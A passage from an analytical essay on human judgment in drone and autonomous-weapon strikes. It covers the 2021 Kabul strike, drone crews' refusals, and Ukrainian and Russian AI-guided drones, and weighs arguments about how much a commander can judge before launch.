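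Chapa's argument applies best when one crew controls both the camera and the weapon and has the right to refuse a strike. It applies much less when the drone scouts for someone else's missiles, even if the drone, its video and its crew are the same.

### Kabul, August 2021

The Kabul strike is a harder case for Chapa, because the people who watched the target were much closer to the decision to fire. On August 29, 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and US intelligence expected another attack. A strike cell in Qatar, a team set up to stop such attacks, mistook the aid worker Zamarai Ahmadi for a threat and followed him as he drove around Kabul, according to Janes'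 *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. His full report is classified, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises it. The strike team had interpreted intelligence reports and watched the car's movements over eight hours, and believed that it was about to be used against US forces. Said found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to fit new evidence to existing beliefs. At his press briefing, he said the whole process, "in which many people are involved", had broken down (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021).

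Eight hours of watching can make observers more confident in a mistake, as an invented example shows. Suppose they start with a 10 per cent suspicion that a driver is a bomber, and then see him make five stops. If an aid worker is as likely as a bomber to make each stop, the stops are no evidence and the suspicion should stay at 10 per cent. But if the observers wrongly treat each stop as twice as likely for a bomber, the odds double five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, and their suspicion rises to 78 per cent.

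As Stanley McChrystal's warning about flat screens suggests, video could show where the car went, but the team had to infer why. There was also a failure of observation. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before launch, which was enough time to call off the attack, but nobody involved in the strike noticed. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," Said told reporters, according to CBS News.

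The judgment gap in the Kabul strike was small by the measures that separated the Reaper from the Tomahawk. People had chosen one particular car, had live video of it, and could have held fire until the last moment, but they judged wrongly. The strike is consistent with Chapa's claim, which is only that remote crews are in a position to judge. It also shows that being in that position helps less than the crews' stories suggest, at least when people are frightened, rushed and already convinced.

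Said asked reporters not to generalise from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises profound questions about the methods the whole programme relies on. The threat and the shortage of time were unusual. But investigators of the Uruzgan strike, where the commander had waited for hours, also described people discounting evidence that didn't fit and command posts failing to pass on important information.

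### What the stories can prove

Bad strikes that crews took part in are much better documented than those they stopped. A missile that kills civilians may lead to an investigation, sworn interviews and press coverage. When a crew refuses to strike, there is usually nothing to investigate, and nobody finds out who the people on the screen were.

Some interventions are more convincing than others. Captain Andy's crew could check the coordinates against the friendly troops' position, and the controller was there to correct the mistake. Clifton's three cases are weaker evidence, because he explains why he was uncomfortable but not whether the strikes would have harmed anyone. Campo's 22 witnesses were sure they had saved lives, but Campo could not check this. People tend to remember their own doubts as justified, and some of the witnesses may have let a real attacker go.

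The stories also can't establish what share of mistaken strikes crews stopped. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that crews stopped 22 strikes that commanders had mistakenly ordered on civilians. If commanders had ordered 30 such strikes in all, crews stopped about 73% of them, but if commanders had ordered 200, crews stopped only 11%. Campo withheld the number of times his interviewees had fired, for security reasons, and neither he nor Chapa knows how many mistaken orders crews carried out.

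The truth about a strike can take a long time to come out. On the day of the Kabul attack, a spokesman for US Central Command said there were no indications of civilian casualties. Documents released in 2023 show that six of nine witnesses had learned almost immediately that the missile might have killed civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. The documents came from a Central Command inquiry that was never completed. The New York Times had to go to court to obtain 66 redacted pages of it (JURIST, *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone*, 2023).

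The choice of witnesses is another difficulty. Some squadrons scheduled particular people to talk to Campo, while others let him walk around and ask for volunteers. Both he and Chapa were serving officers who had flown drones, which probably made crews more willing to talk but may also have encouraged them to defend a shared profession. Campo noticed that many were eager to answer their critics. Outsiders have little to compare these accounts with. In *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Jevglevskaja and Galliott (2019) point out that security rules forbid crews to discuss the details of their work with anyone who lacks a clearance and a need to know. Crew members who do speak publicly have also been accused of disloyalty.

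The interviews show that drone crews sometimes stop strikes for reasons that occur to them while they are watching. This disproves the view that remote crews can only carry out orders, a view that Sparrow's prediction comes close to. It is still unknown how reliably crews stop strikes in this way, and the two disasters can't show that either, because they became famous for going wrong.

### The authority to refuse

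Crews also need permission to act on what they see. A recurring theme of Chapa's interviews, "though not universal", was that commanders at squadron level and above would support a pilot who used judgment, especially one who held back.

This support matters because many people may be watching the same video and expecting a strike, as they were at the culvert. Technical Sergeant Megan, who also trains sensor operators, told Chapa that conversations with JTACs could become tense, though she hesitated to call them heated. She thought most crews were very good at standing their ground. A pilot who expects trouble for refusing has a strong reason to give in, because a refusal can be proved right only if someone later learns that the target was innocent.

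The pilot has authority within the crew. Captain Shaun described a refusal on the Reaper by saying that it was his weapon, his sensor operator didn't like the shot, and they weren't doing it. The sensor operator's doubts counted because the pilot chose to listen. In Captain Andy's story, too, the sensor operator gave the first warning. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer wanted Chapa's book to say more about how sensor operators contribute to these decisions. The omission is important because the person who steers the camera may be the first to see a reason not to fire.

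Four of the people Campo interviewed had taken steps to avoid killing altogether. Two told their superiors, who moved them away from missions likely to involve a strike. The other two hid it. Four more interviewees said they were averse to killing but went ahead out of duty or loyalty to their squadron. A commander might punish a general reluctance to kill but welcome doubt about a particular target. Yet someone who is hiding that reluctance may find it harder to voice doubt about a target, for fear that colleagues will take it as an excuse.

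The Uruzgan case shows that permission to refuse a shot does not always help. The Predator crew did not fire, so they had no shot to refuse, but they could have reported their evidence accurately, including evidence of civilians. McChrystal punished six officers and ordered a review of counterinsurgency training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also asked the Air Force to investigate the crew further, with a view to changing crew training.

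It is unclear how far such habits extend beyond the United States. Chapa notes that British, French, Italian, Australian and Dutch Reaper crews have trained alongside American crews and may have absorbed the same expectations.

### Whether the distance made killing easy

A crew with a clear view and full authority will still not stop a bad strike if they don't care about the people on the screen. Critics of drones feared this indifference. Around 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, warned of a "PlayStation mentality". That same year the ethicists Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est wrote of "cubicle warriors" who might not be fully aware that the blips they aimed at were human beings.

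Ninety-four per cent of the crew members Campo interviewed reported an emotional, social or cognitive response to their first kill. About a third reported negative emotions. None of the interviewees thought flying a drone in combat was like playing a video game. Fourteen said they sometimes or often felt mentally disconnected from the fighting, but 13 of those had also reacted to their first kill. Several said they felt closer to the war than they had in crewed aircraft, because they stayed to watch people collect the bodies and hold the funerals.

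*The Distance Paradox* (Lee, 2018) reports something similar among British Reaper crews. Lee writes that since the beginning of air power, airmen had grown more distant from their targets both physically and psychologically. The Reaper put crews continents away from their targets but brought them as close visually and emotionally as aircrew were in the First World War. A Lawfare article co-written by a drone aviator with ten years of remote combat experience likewise reports that many crews connected more deeply with the experience of killing.

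There is only weak evidence that drone crews were widely traumatised, as some later accounts claimed. In 2014 Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 drone operators for the Air Force and found that 4.3 per cent reported moderate to extreme symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Estimates for troops returning from the battlefield range from 4 to 18 per cent. In his book Chapa rejects both this stereotype and its opposite, and describes crews as "emotionally engaged in their lethal work yet not ravaged by PTSD", with some exceptions.

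Campo points out that the 2014 survey combined pilots and sensor operators with intelligence and support staff, and people who had killed with people who hadn't, so a low average could conceal a higher rate among those who fired. Campo also warned in 2015 that nobody had the data to say whether drone crews were more or less affected than the crews of ordinary aircraft. Chapa has since claimed that the rates of high risk for post-traumatic stress are "exactly the same" in the two groups, a stronger claim than either the 2014 figures or Campo's interviews support.

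Campo found that danger to friendly troops produced the highest rates of emotional response in drone crews, even though the crews had usually never met the people they were protecting. This may be his most useful finding for understanding the judgment gap. Attachment to those troops could make a crew take great care over a strike, as it did when Captain Andy's crew refused to fire on their own side. It could also make a crew quicker to interpret three vehicles on a road as an attack. Campo's data can't show how often either happens, but they do show that caring about the war is separate from judging it accurately.

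All this evidence comes from people who watched the target themselves, and most of them also fired or guided the weapon. At a conference in 2024, a student asked Chapa whether people who kill with the help of AI would become indifferent to human life. He replied, "I don't think anybody knows." He said outsiders had been wrong about drone crews, and that it had taken years of study to find that out. He suspected that someone further back in the causal chain, rather than physically further away, would feel less closely connected to the harm, but he did not know what would follow from that. He did not want the armed forces to use such weapons for ten years before asking these questions.

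## Weapons that find their targets after launch

A drone crew can call off a strike only while a radio link connects them to the drone. The Reaper crews whom Chapa interviewed could usually rely on theirs, since the insurgents they fought had little means of breaking it. In Ukraine both armies constantly break such links, so engineers have built weapons that do some of the crew's work. As weapons do more of that work, the last human judgment comes earlier in the attack.

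### Why jamming favours onboard autonomy

A pilot and a drone exchange commands and video by radio, and a jammer blocks one or both with radio noise. Jamming often works best at the end of a flight. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so if a pilot ten kilometres away and a jammer 100 metres away transmit with equal power, the noise reaching the drone is 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's commands. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency can make up much of the difference, but if the jammer is mounted on the target, its advantage grows as the drone approaches. A Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Mex used a drone that could lock on to a tank and keep flying after the signal failed. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he says in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*.

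Autonomy is only one way to counter jamming. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block, though the cable limits how far they can fly. Ukraine also uses large numbers of the Hornet, an American-designed attack drone. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym*, Russian analysts who studied its wreckage found that its control link shares frequencies with the Russian army's own radios, so Russian units cannot jam it without also jamming their own communications. Such advantages may not last. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned device became obsolete within three months. The team's later system uses a neural network to navigate by sight when jamming has cut every radio and satellite signal.

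*Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes Russian drones that find their way by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Such a drone may still be flying to coordinates that a person picked, so this kind of navigation need not affect who chooses the target. The judgment gap widens in a different way when software also chooses what to hit at the end of the route.

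*Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), a US Navy officer's article on autonomous weapons, lists other pressures toward autonomy besides jamming: the lower cost of uncrewed systems, a reduced willingness to risk soldiers' lives, competition with rival powers, and fighting too fast for people to follow. Fibre-optic cable counters jamming but does not address these other pressures.

### Homing on a target that a person has marked

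The most common form of autonomy in Ukrainian attack drones is "target lock". Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, described it to Business Insider, as relayed by UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. The operator flies the drone by its camera, finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then follows that object in the image and corrects the drone's course, even if the link to the operator fails. Jamming can break the link, and so can a Hornet's steep dive, by swinging its antenna away from the Starlink satellites that carry the signal.

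The operator selects the target, and software steers the weapon to it. While the link to the weapon holds, the operator sees video and can normally still break off the attack. Once the link fails, the video stops and nobody can break off the attack.

The interval without control is usually short. According to Russian analyses reported by Aktuálně.cz, the Hornet locks on at half a kilometre and attacks at 200 kilometres an hour, so it reaches the target in nine seconds, less time than a Reaper's missile often spends in the air. Target lock therefore leaves a small judgment gap by three of the four measures: the judgment is seconds old, the operator had live video, and the operator chose one particular vehicle. The gap is larger on the fourth measure, the power to stop the attack, although an operator who noticed a child in the last nine seconds would have little time to react even with a perfect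 link.

The jammer, not the software, takes control away from the operator. Without target lock, a jammed drone would crash somewhere nobody chose. But the software does remove one accidental protection, because losing the signal used to make mistaken attacks fail along with justified ones.

A target lock is less reassuring if the software can lose the target. A drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with a vehicle crossing uneven ground. If the software loses a truck behind some trees and locks onto a similar one on the other side, it has in effect selected a new target, and the operator may have no video by then.

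The interval between the last human judgment and the strike can also be longer than nine seconds. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine says that some of these drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route using AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. For those drones, people made the last judgment when they planned the route. That judgment was probably still sound when the drones arrived, because a parked aircraft at a military base is easy to identify in advance and remains a military target while the drone is on its way.

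For most of the war, weapons in ordinary use had about this much autonomy at most, though some now have more. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, found that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify the target. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) described military AI in March 2026 as mainly human-in-the-loop, and in August Zhluktenko said much the same about every system then on the battlefield.

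### Searching an area for a kind of target

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that can search for a target before it dives. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, hunts for radars by their signals, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. Few civilian objects transmit in quite the same way as a radar. Software can now also search camera images for trucks, guns or people, which give off no such signal.

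In a fully autonomous search, a person chooses an area, the kinds of object to attack, and perhaps a time limit. The drone flies to the area, and its software compares its camera images with examples from its training. When something matches well enough, the drone attacks it. The person may never see the object, and cannot stop the attack without a link to the drone.

The Hornet can apparently work in something like this way. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them on to Russian targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). An officer from Ukraine's Azov Corps described a less automatic process in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting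 Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Each unit has its own section of road and sends drones there "in hunting mode". Intelligence staff tell the unit which types of vehicle and cargo to look for, and both the AI and the operator select targets.

These accounts are compatible with Zhluktenko's, because one drone can operate in several modes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition may switch during a mission between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that software carries out alone. Determining the judgment gap when a Hornet destroys a truck therefore requires knowing whether anyone was watching when the drone selected it. No public figures show how often someone was. 24 Канал's *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026) reported in early September that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. If only one in a hundred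 selected its own target, there would have been over 100 such attacks. The US Army also uses the Hornet, so far in training exercises, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

With target lock, a person chooses a particular truck, but with an area search they choose only a description, such as a type of truck on a stretch of road. Vehicles that nobody has looked at can fit that description, including some that were elsewhere when the drone took off. Suppose an officer sends drones to attack fuel tankers on 40 kilometres of road behind the front. A tanker supplying an armoured brigade fits the description, and so does one taking heating oil to a hospital. An operator watching them might notice a military escort or the turning to the hospital. The software could correctly identify both as fuel tankers, and one of the attacks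 would still be wrong. High accuracy at recognising objects therefore doesn't guarantee discrimination in the moral and legal sense. The Azov officer's instructions refer to cargo as well as vehicles, but a camera usually cannot see what is inside a truck.

The US definitions fit this case awkwardly. They allow a semiautonomous weapon to engage "specific target groups." A column of tanks that someone has seen is such a group, but "tankers on this road" would qualify only if the term were read so loosely that almost any search would be semiautonomous. It therefore seems better to call a weapon that conducts the search by itself autonomous.

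A boundary on the map can limit the damage. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that selected and bombed a target but relied on a map drawn by a person. However, a boundary only works if the drone navigates accurately. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself may make an error along the way and then threaten civilians or friendly troops. He expected operators to keep guiding drones to the right area before letting them search.

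### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, about six Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They believe operators programmed the drones to fly to the station and left the final choice of target to software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The drones had cameras but no antennas, so nobody could watch through them or call them back.

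Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the newspaper that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. If that is right, the software did not target the victims, and the immediate cause was a failure of flight rather than recognition. A pilot with working video might have pulled up. But people had decided to send explosives into a city to burn a petrol station, which put civilians at risk however well the drone flew.

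The evidence comes largely from one side of the war. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia did confirm that the modules the reporters photographed were its Jetson Orin minicomputers. Investigators were lucky that the computers were not encrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the drone's target list. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes a suspected violation hard to verify and easy to deny.

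Ukraine is experimenting with the same kind of weapon. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Crimea against fuel stores and military equipment, and that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. However, Valle (2026) writes in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

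### Armed drones that fly with a crewed jet

Another way to counter jamming is to put the operator closer to the drone. A "loyal wingman" is a drone that accompanies a crewed fighter and takes instructions from the fighter's pilot. The US Air Force calls such drones collaborative combat aircraft, and its first two prototypes, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in August and October 2025.

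Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025), sets out the military case for loyal wingmen, drones that fly beside a crewed jet, before criticising it. The Reaper drone worked well in Afghanistan and Iraq because nobody there could contest the airspace. Against an enemy such as China, it would be vulnerable to air defences, and its long-distance link would be a liability. Western air forces have also been buying fewer crewed fighters to save money, and loyal wingmen could restore the numbers. They could carry weapons and sensors, jam enemy radars or serve as decoys, and an air force could accept losing some. Frank Kendall, when he was Secretary of the Air Force, imagined up to five drones beside one jet, with the pilot calling plays like a quarterback. A link of a few kilometres is harder to jam than one between continents. It also avoids a delay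 of a few seconds, which could matter if a civilian walked into the path of a missile.

The pilot might tell the drones to fly in a certain direction and search for certain kinds of object. Software would fly them, work their sensors and identify possible targets. If the drones must wait for approval of each target, the pilot judges one object seconds before the attack. If they may fire unless the pilot intervenes, the pilot's last judgment could be the original instruction, given many minutes earlier and covering a whole class of objects. Enemark thinks American loyal wingmen would belong to the Pentagon's operator-supervised category, which allows the second arrangement. He also cites a 2022 speech in which Jon Norman, a Raytheon vice president, reportedly said that a pilot might send armed drones close to an enemy position "and have them just fire at will".

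In principle, the pilot can see what the drones see and stop them at any time. Enemark doubts that this would give the pilot much control in a dogfight. He considers control meaningful only if a person has time to check what the software proposes and override it before it does harm. A pilot who is avoiding missiles while five drones send lists of targets might miss an airliner that the software had labelled as hostile. Cutting the radio delay by two seconds will not help if the pilot doesn't look at the screen for thirty seconds.

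Some military planners have suggested using brain-computer interfaces to help pilots react faster. These devices, worn on the scalp or implanted in the brain, turn neural signals into commands for a machine and could also send data back. Neural reactions are faster than hand movements, so a pilot with such a device might stop a bad strike that a pilot using a touchscreen would be too slow to prevent. Researchers at RAND have predicted that the devices could become the only way for people to keep pace with machines in war.

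Enemark accepts the possible benefit but thinks two dangers outweigh it. The first is to pilots with implants who are taken prisoner. Soldiers may not kill an enemy who has been captured and disarmed, but a pilot who could still summon an armed drone by thinking would not really be disarmed. Captors might kill such a pilot or cut out the implant, and might treat every captured pilot the same way on suspicion. The second danger is that a pilot who receives the software's output directly in the brain, rather than on a screen, might stop experiencing it as something separate. Overriding the machine would then no longer make sense to the pilot responsible for doing so.

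The first danger looks avoidable, because it applies only to implants and Enemark accepts that a strong enough jamming signal would cut the connection. The second matters more for the judgment gap. The time between judgment and effect might shrink almost to zero, while the judgment became less and less the pilot's own. But this is conjecture about a device that no air force has flown in combat. A simpler objection is that the interface mainly saves the time it takes to move a hand. Working out whether a distant aircraft is an airliner takes much longer, and faster signals would not supply the missing evidence. Enemark recommends building drones that an ordinary pilot can control. One way to do this is to slow down the software, but he expects resistance to that because commanders want to act faster than their enemies.

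The three types compare as follows on the four measures.

| Weapon | Time from last judgment to effect | What the person can see | How specific the choice is | Power to refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with target lock, after losing its link | About nine seconds for a Hornet | Live video until the link fails | One marked object | None once the link fails |
| Loitering munition searching without a link | Minutes to hours | Nothing after launch | A kind of object in an area | Cancellation before launch only |
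| Loyal wingman with a working link | Seconds if the pilot approves each target; longer under a standing instruction | The drones' sensor data, attention permitting | One object, or a kind of object | Throughout, if the pilot has time |

### The chance that a civilian arrives

The times in the table matter because civilians can enter a target area after a person last judges it. Suppose the area contains no civilians at that point, and that they then arrive at random at an average rate of 0.1 an hour. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−0.1*t*). For 30 seconds, a generous allowance for target lock, it is about 0.08 per cent. For one hour it is 9.5 per cent, and for five hours 39 per cent. An hour is realistic for a long flight, since even at its attack speed a Hornet needs 48 minutes to cover 160 kilometres.

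These numbers depend on the assumptions that the arrival rate is constant, arrivals are independent, nobody intervenes, and whoever arrives stays until the attack. A real street is busier at noon than at midnight, and a family walking together has to count as a single arrival because its members don't arrive independently. The assumption that people stay makes a large difference. If every visitor left after half an hour, the chance of finding someone there would never exceed 4.9 per cent, however long the weapon had been in the air. Delay is therefore most dangerous at places where people arrive and stay, such as a house or a shelter.

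People soon leave a road, but many more arrive than at a remote depot. If ten civilian vehicles arrive every hour, rather than the depot's one every ten hours, there is an 8 per cent chance that one will arrive during a 30-second delay. A short delay on a busy road can therefore be nearly as risky as an hour's delay at the depot.

Software on the weapon could reduce these risks, without a faster weapon or a better link, by looking for civilians just before the attack and aborting if it found any. If it detected them nine times out of ten, the 39 per cent risk over five hours would fall to 3.9 per cent, well below the risk of a one-hour flight without a check.

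However, the check would have to work in the place where the weapon was used. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how AI models can perform much worse in conditions that differ from their training, even when a person would consider the differences irrelevant. Their example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. If the check noticed civilians only half the time in an unfamiliar city, the five-hour risk would be about 20 per cent, and commanders who had read the original test results might not know it. Every drone with the same software would also tend to make the same mistake. If false alarms turned drones away from too many real targets, users would have a reason to make the check less sensitive.

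Even a perfect check would not narrow the judgment gap, because no person would have judged who was present when the weapon arrived. The same is true of the imagined missiles at Khost that steered themselves into the desert.

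## Whether judgment can be exercised before launch

A program that aborts an attack when it detects civilians may save lives, but the last human judgment still comes at launch or earlier. SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. Some officers and lawyers reply that this distance need not matter, because a commander who knows the weapon, the area it will search and the hours it will fly has already made the judgment that counts.

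In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues at length that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. He borrows a principle from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who holds that people have exercised appropriate judgment if the weapon's actions follow directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.

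The argument depends on four premises:

1. Armed forces have long used weapons that nobody can recall and that strike targets nobody has individually seen.
2. These weapons were acceptable because people had judged the weapon, the place and the time beforehand.
3. A commander can know as much about an autonomous weapon and what it will attack.
4. What the commander knows at launch will still be true when the weapon strikes.

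### What armed forces have accepted

Weapons of this kind exist. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army fired artillery rounds that each released two small munitions on parachutes. Each munition scanned a circle about 150 metres across and fired down at any armoured vehicle it recognised. Deveraux reports that the munitions destroyed nearly 50 Iraqi vehicles. The CAPTOR, an American naval mine of the Cold War, lay on the seabed listening for submarines and launched a homing torpedo when it detected one. Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, can fire at incoming missiles under conditions the crew set in advance.

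Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a fighter pilot who has seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers. They think this pilot has meaningful control. In Just Security, they added that a standard that rules out weapons used for decades without controversy must have missed what is new about autonomy. Their argument is a good reason not to require a live view of every target.

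But armed forces accepted only some of these weapons. In the 1980s the US Navy built a version of the Tomahawk that flew over the horizon and searched a wide area for enemy ships by radar, but never fired one at an enemy. The Air Force and Army then developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, the closest precedent for today's searching drones, which could loiter over a broad area and look for vehicles. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon decided not to field it. Cost was one objection to such weapons, but Work says Pentagon leaders also feared unintended attacks, especially with larger search areas or longer missions.

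Long use doesn't prove that a weapon is acceptable. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for generations before most states banned them by treaty. Because current practice already limits human control, Roff and Moyes (2021) leave open how far it should determine what people expect of future weapons.

### Why the older weapons were tolerable

The weapons that stayed in use had features that made advance judgment fairly reliable. A shell lands soon after firing, close to where the crew aimed it. The CAPTOR could wait much longer, but few civilian objects sound like a submarine. A ship's crew has only seconds to react to an incoming missile, and civilian aircraft don't normally fly at a warship the way a missile does.

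The circle that the Army's munition scanned covers about 0.018 square kilometres. A drone that searches 40 kilometres of road and 50 metres on either side covers four square kilometres, about 226 times as much. If the munition scans for 30 seconds and the drone for an hour, the drone searches for 120 times as long. With equally dense traffic, it has roughly 27,000 times as many opportunities to mistake a civilian vehicle for a target. Better recognition software could offset some of this increase, but it would have to be far better.

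At the United Nations in 2018, the US delegation compared an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fire on the same ground. The comparison is fair for a headquarters, because the whole complex is a military objective. Commanders don't rely on a shell to distinguish between targets, but on a public road, where only some of the traffic is a military objective, they have to rely on the autonomous weapon's software to do so.

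Another defence of advance judgment is that many people share in it. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, takes an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof in which an F-16 pilot flies through bad weather to bomb an enemy position he cannot see. He trusts his briefing, the aircraft's computer and a targeting cell, including a lawyer, that reviewed the target beforehand. Ekelhof concludes that control in modern war is spread over many people. She is right, and planners with time and legal advice may well judge better than a hurried strike cell like the one that misread Ahmadi's movements in Kabul. But the targeting cell had examined the particular position the pilot bombed, whereas nobody in the chain has examined the particular tanker that a drone finds when it searches for fuel tankers.

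### What the commander knows about the weapon

Horowitz and Scharre argue that operators need enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that an attack is lawful. The older weapons are easy to understand. A soldier can learn what weight sets off a mine, and a naval officer what sounds trigger a CAPTOR. It is much harder to predict what a neural network trained on thousands of pictures will classify as a truck.

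The Pentagon's directive requires that the people who work with autonomous systems be able to explain them. Deveraux doubts that machine learning can always meet this requirement and suggests relying more on audits after the event. An audit may prevent the next mistake, but the commander cannot use it to judge the weapon before the first launch. McFarland warns in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that automated systems tend to fail in situations their developers did not provide for. A commander therefore cannot predict from a good record in trials when a weapon will fail.

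Deveraux's remedy is to train and certify the people who plan these missions. He also proposes a checklist that makes them set flight paths, engagement areas and the time a weapon may operate without human contact. From these steps, the commander would know where the weapon will go and for how long, but not what it will encounter there.

### Chapa's cases in the air, at sea and on land

How much a commander can decide before launch depends on where the fighting takes place. In his 2024 lecture, Chapa asked his audience to consider whether technology could meet the demands of discrimination and proportionality in each of several kinds of battle.

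Chapa began with air combat against a peer, an enemy with comparable forces. He thinks machines can handle discrimination here, because the sky contains few kinds of object and American crews have identified aircraft beyond visual range for decades. He expects proportionality to pose little difficulty, since civilians are rarely close to an enemy fighter in an air war. His claim about proportionality seems safer than his claim about discrimination. The Patriot system shot down an American F/A-18 as well as the British Tornado, killing three aircrew in all, according to *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* by ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign for limits on military robots. The enemy can also make both problems harder by flying close to airliners or over a city, where wreckage would fall on people.

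Chapa makes a similar case for warships at sea. Sensors can distinguish an aircraft carrier from a cruise ship, and a strike on the carrier endangers the cruise ship only if the two are very close together. This is plausible on the open ocean, where a ship cannot hide among buildings. But an enemy captain can sail into a harbour full of civilian vessels while the missile is in flight.

The case changes if the enemy uses fishing boats for military purposes. A boat's shape no longer shows what it is doing, and planners ashore may know only that some boats in the fleet are working for the enemy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 boats have a military role, and a sensor that reads radio signals correctly flags 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It will flag 45 military boats and about 48 civilian ones, so more than half of the attacks would hit fishermen. The enemy can make the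 result worse by keeping its boats silent or giving civilian crews the same radios. Proportionality is also harder to judge, since even a boat with a military role may have civilians aboard. Chapa advises leaving this problem for people to solve.

Chapa's last case is a tank on land. Discrimination is harder than at sea because radar also picks up houses, railways and terrain, though he thinks machines may manage it. Proportionality depends entirely on what surrounds the tank. A commander can approve an attack hours ahead if the tank is dozens of miles from the nearest civilian, but the same attack may kill children if the crew parks it in a schoolyard. An enemy can do this easily and within minutes. Using civilians as shields is unlawful, but the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to the children.

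The military advantage of a strike also changes with time. Destroying a tank that is about to overrun a position gives the attacker a greater military advantage than destroying the same tank after its unit has begun to withdraw. Software that recognised the school would still need information about the course of the battle to determine how much harm would be excessive.

Chapa concludes that Western states should develop and test these weapons first where discrimination and proportionality are easiest to achieve, and decide for each operation where to keep people involved. His lecture therefore supports judgment before launch in some kinds of war but gives it little support in others.

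### Weapons bought for one war and used in another

Even where both principles are satisfied, Chapa sees a difficulty with necessity, the rule against causing avoidable harm. Advocates of autonomous weapons often say that the United States needs them to deter China and, if deterrence fails, defeat it. Chapa asks what will stop the armed forces, once they own the weapons, from using them in low-intensity conflicts in the Middle East or Africa. He wants the United States to restrict them to the kind of war that justified buying them, and admits that this will take self-discipline.

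The worry is serious because the justification for semiautonomous weapons often depends on the enemy's ability to jam a drone's link to its pilot. Jamming may make a remotely piloted drone useless against China, but a Reaper crew facing insurgents who cannot jam the link could watch the target and refuse to fire. If the crew would be expected to harm fewer civilians without a greater burden on the attacker, necessity requires using the crew.

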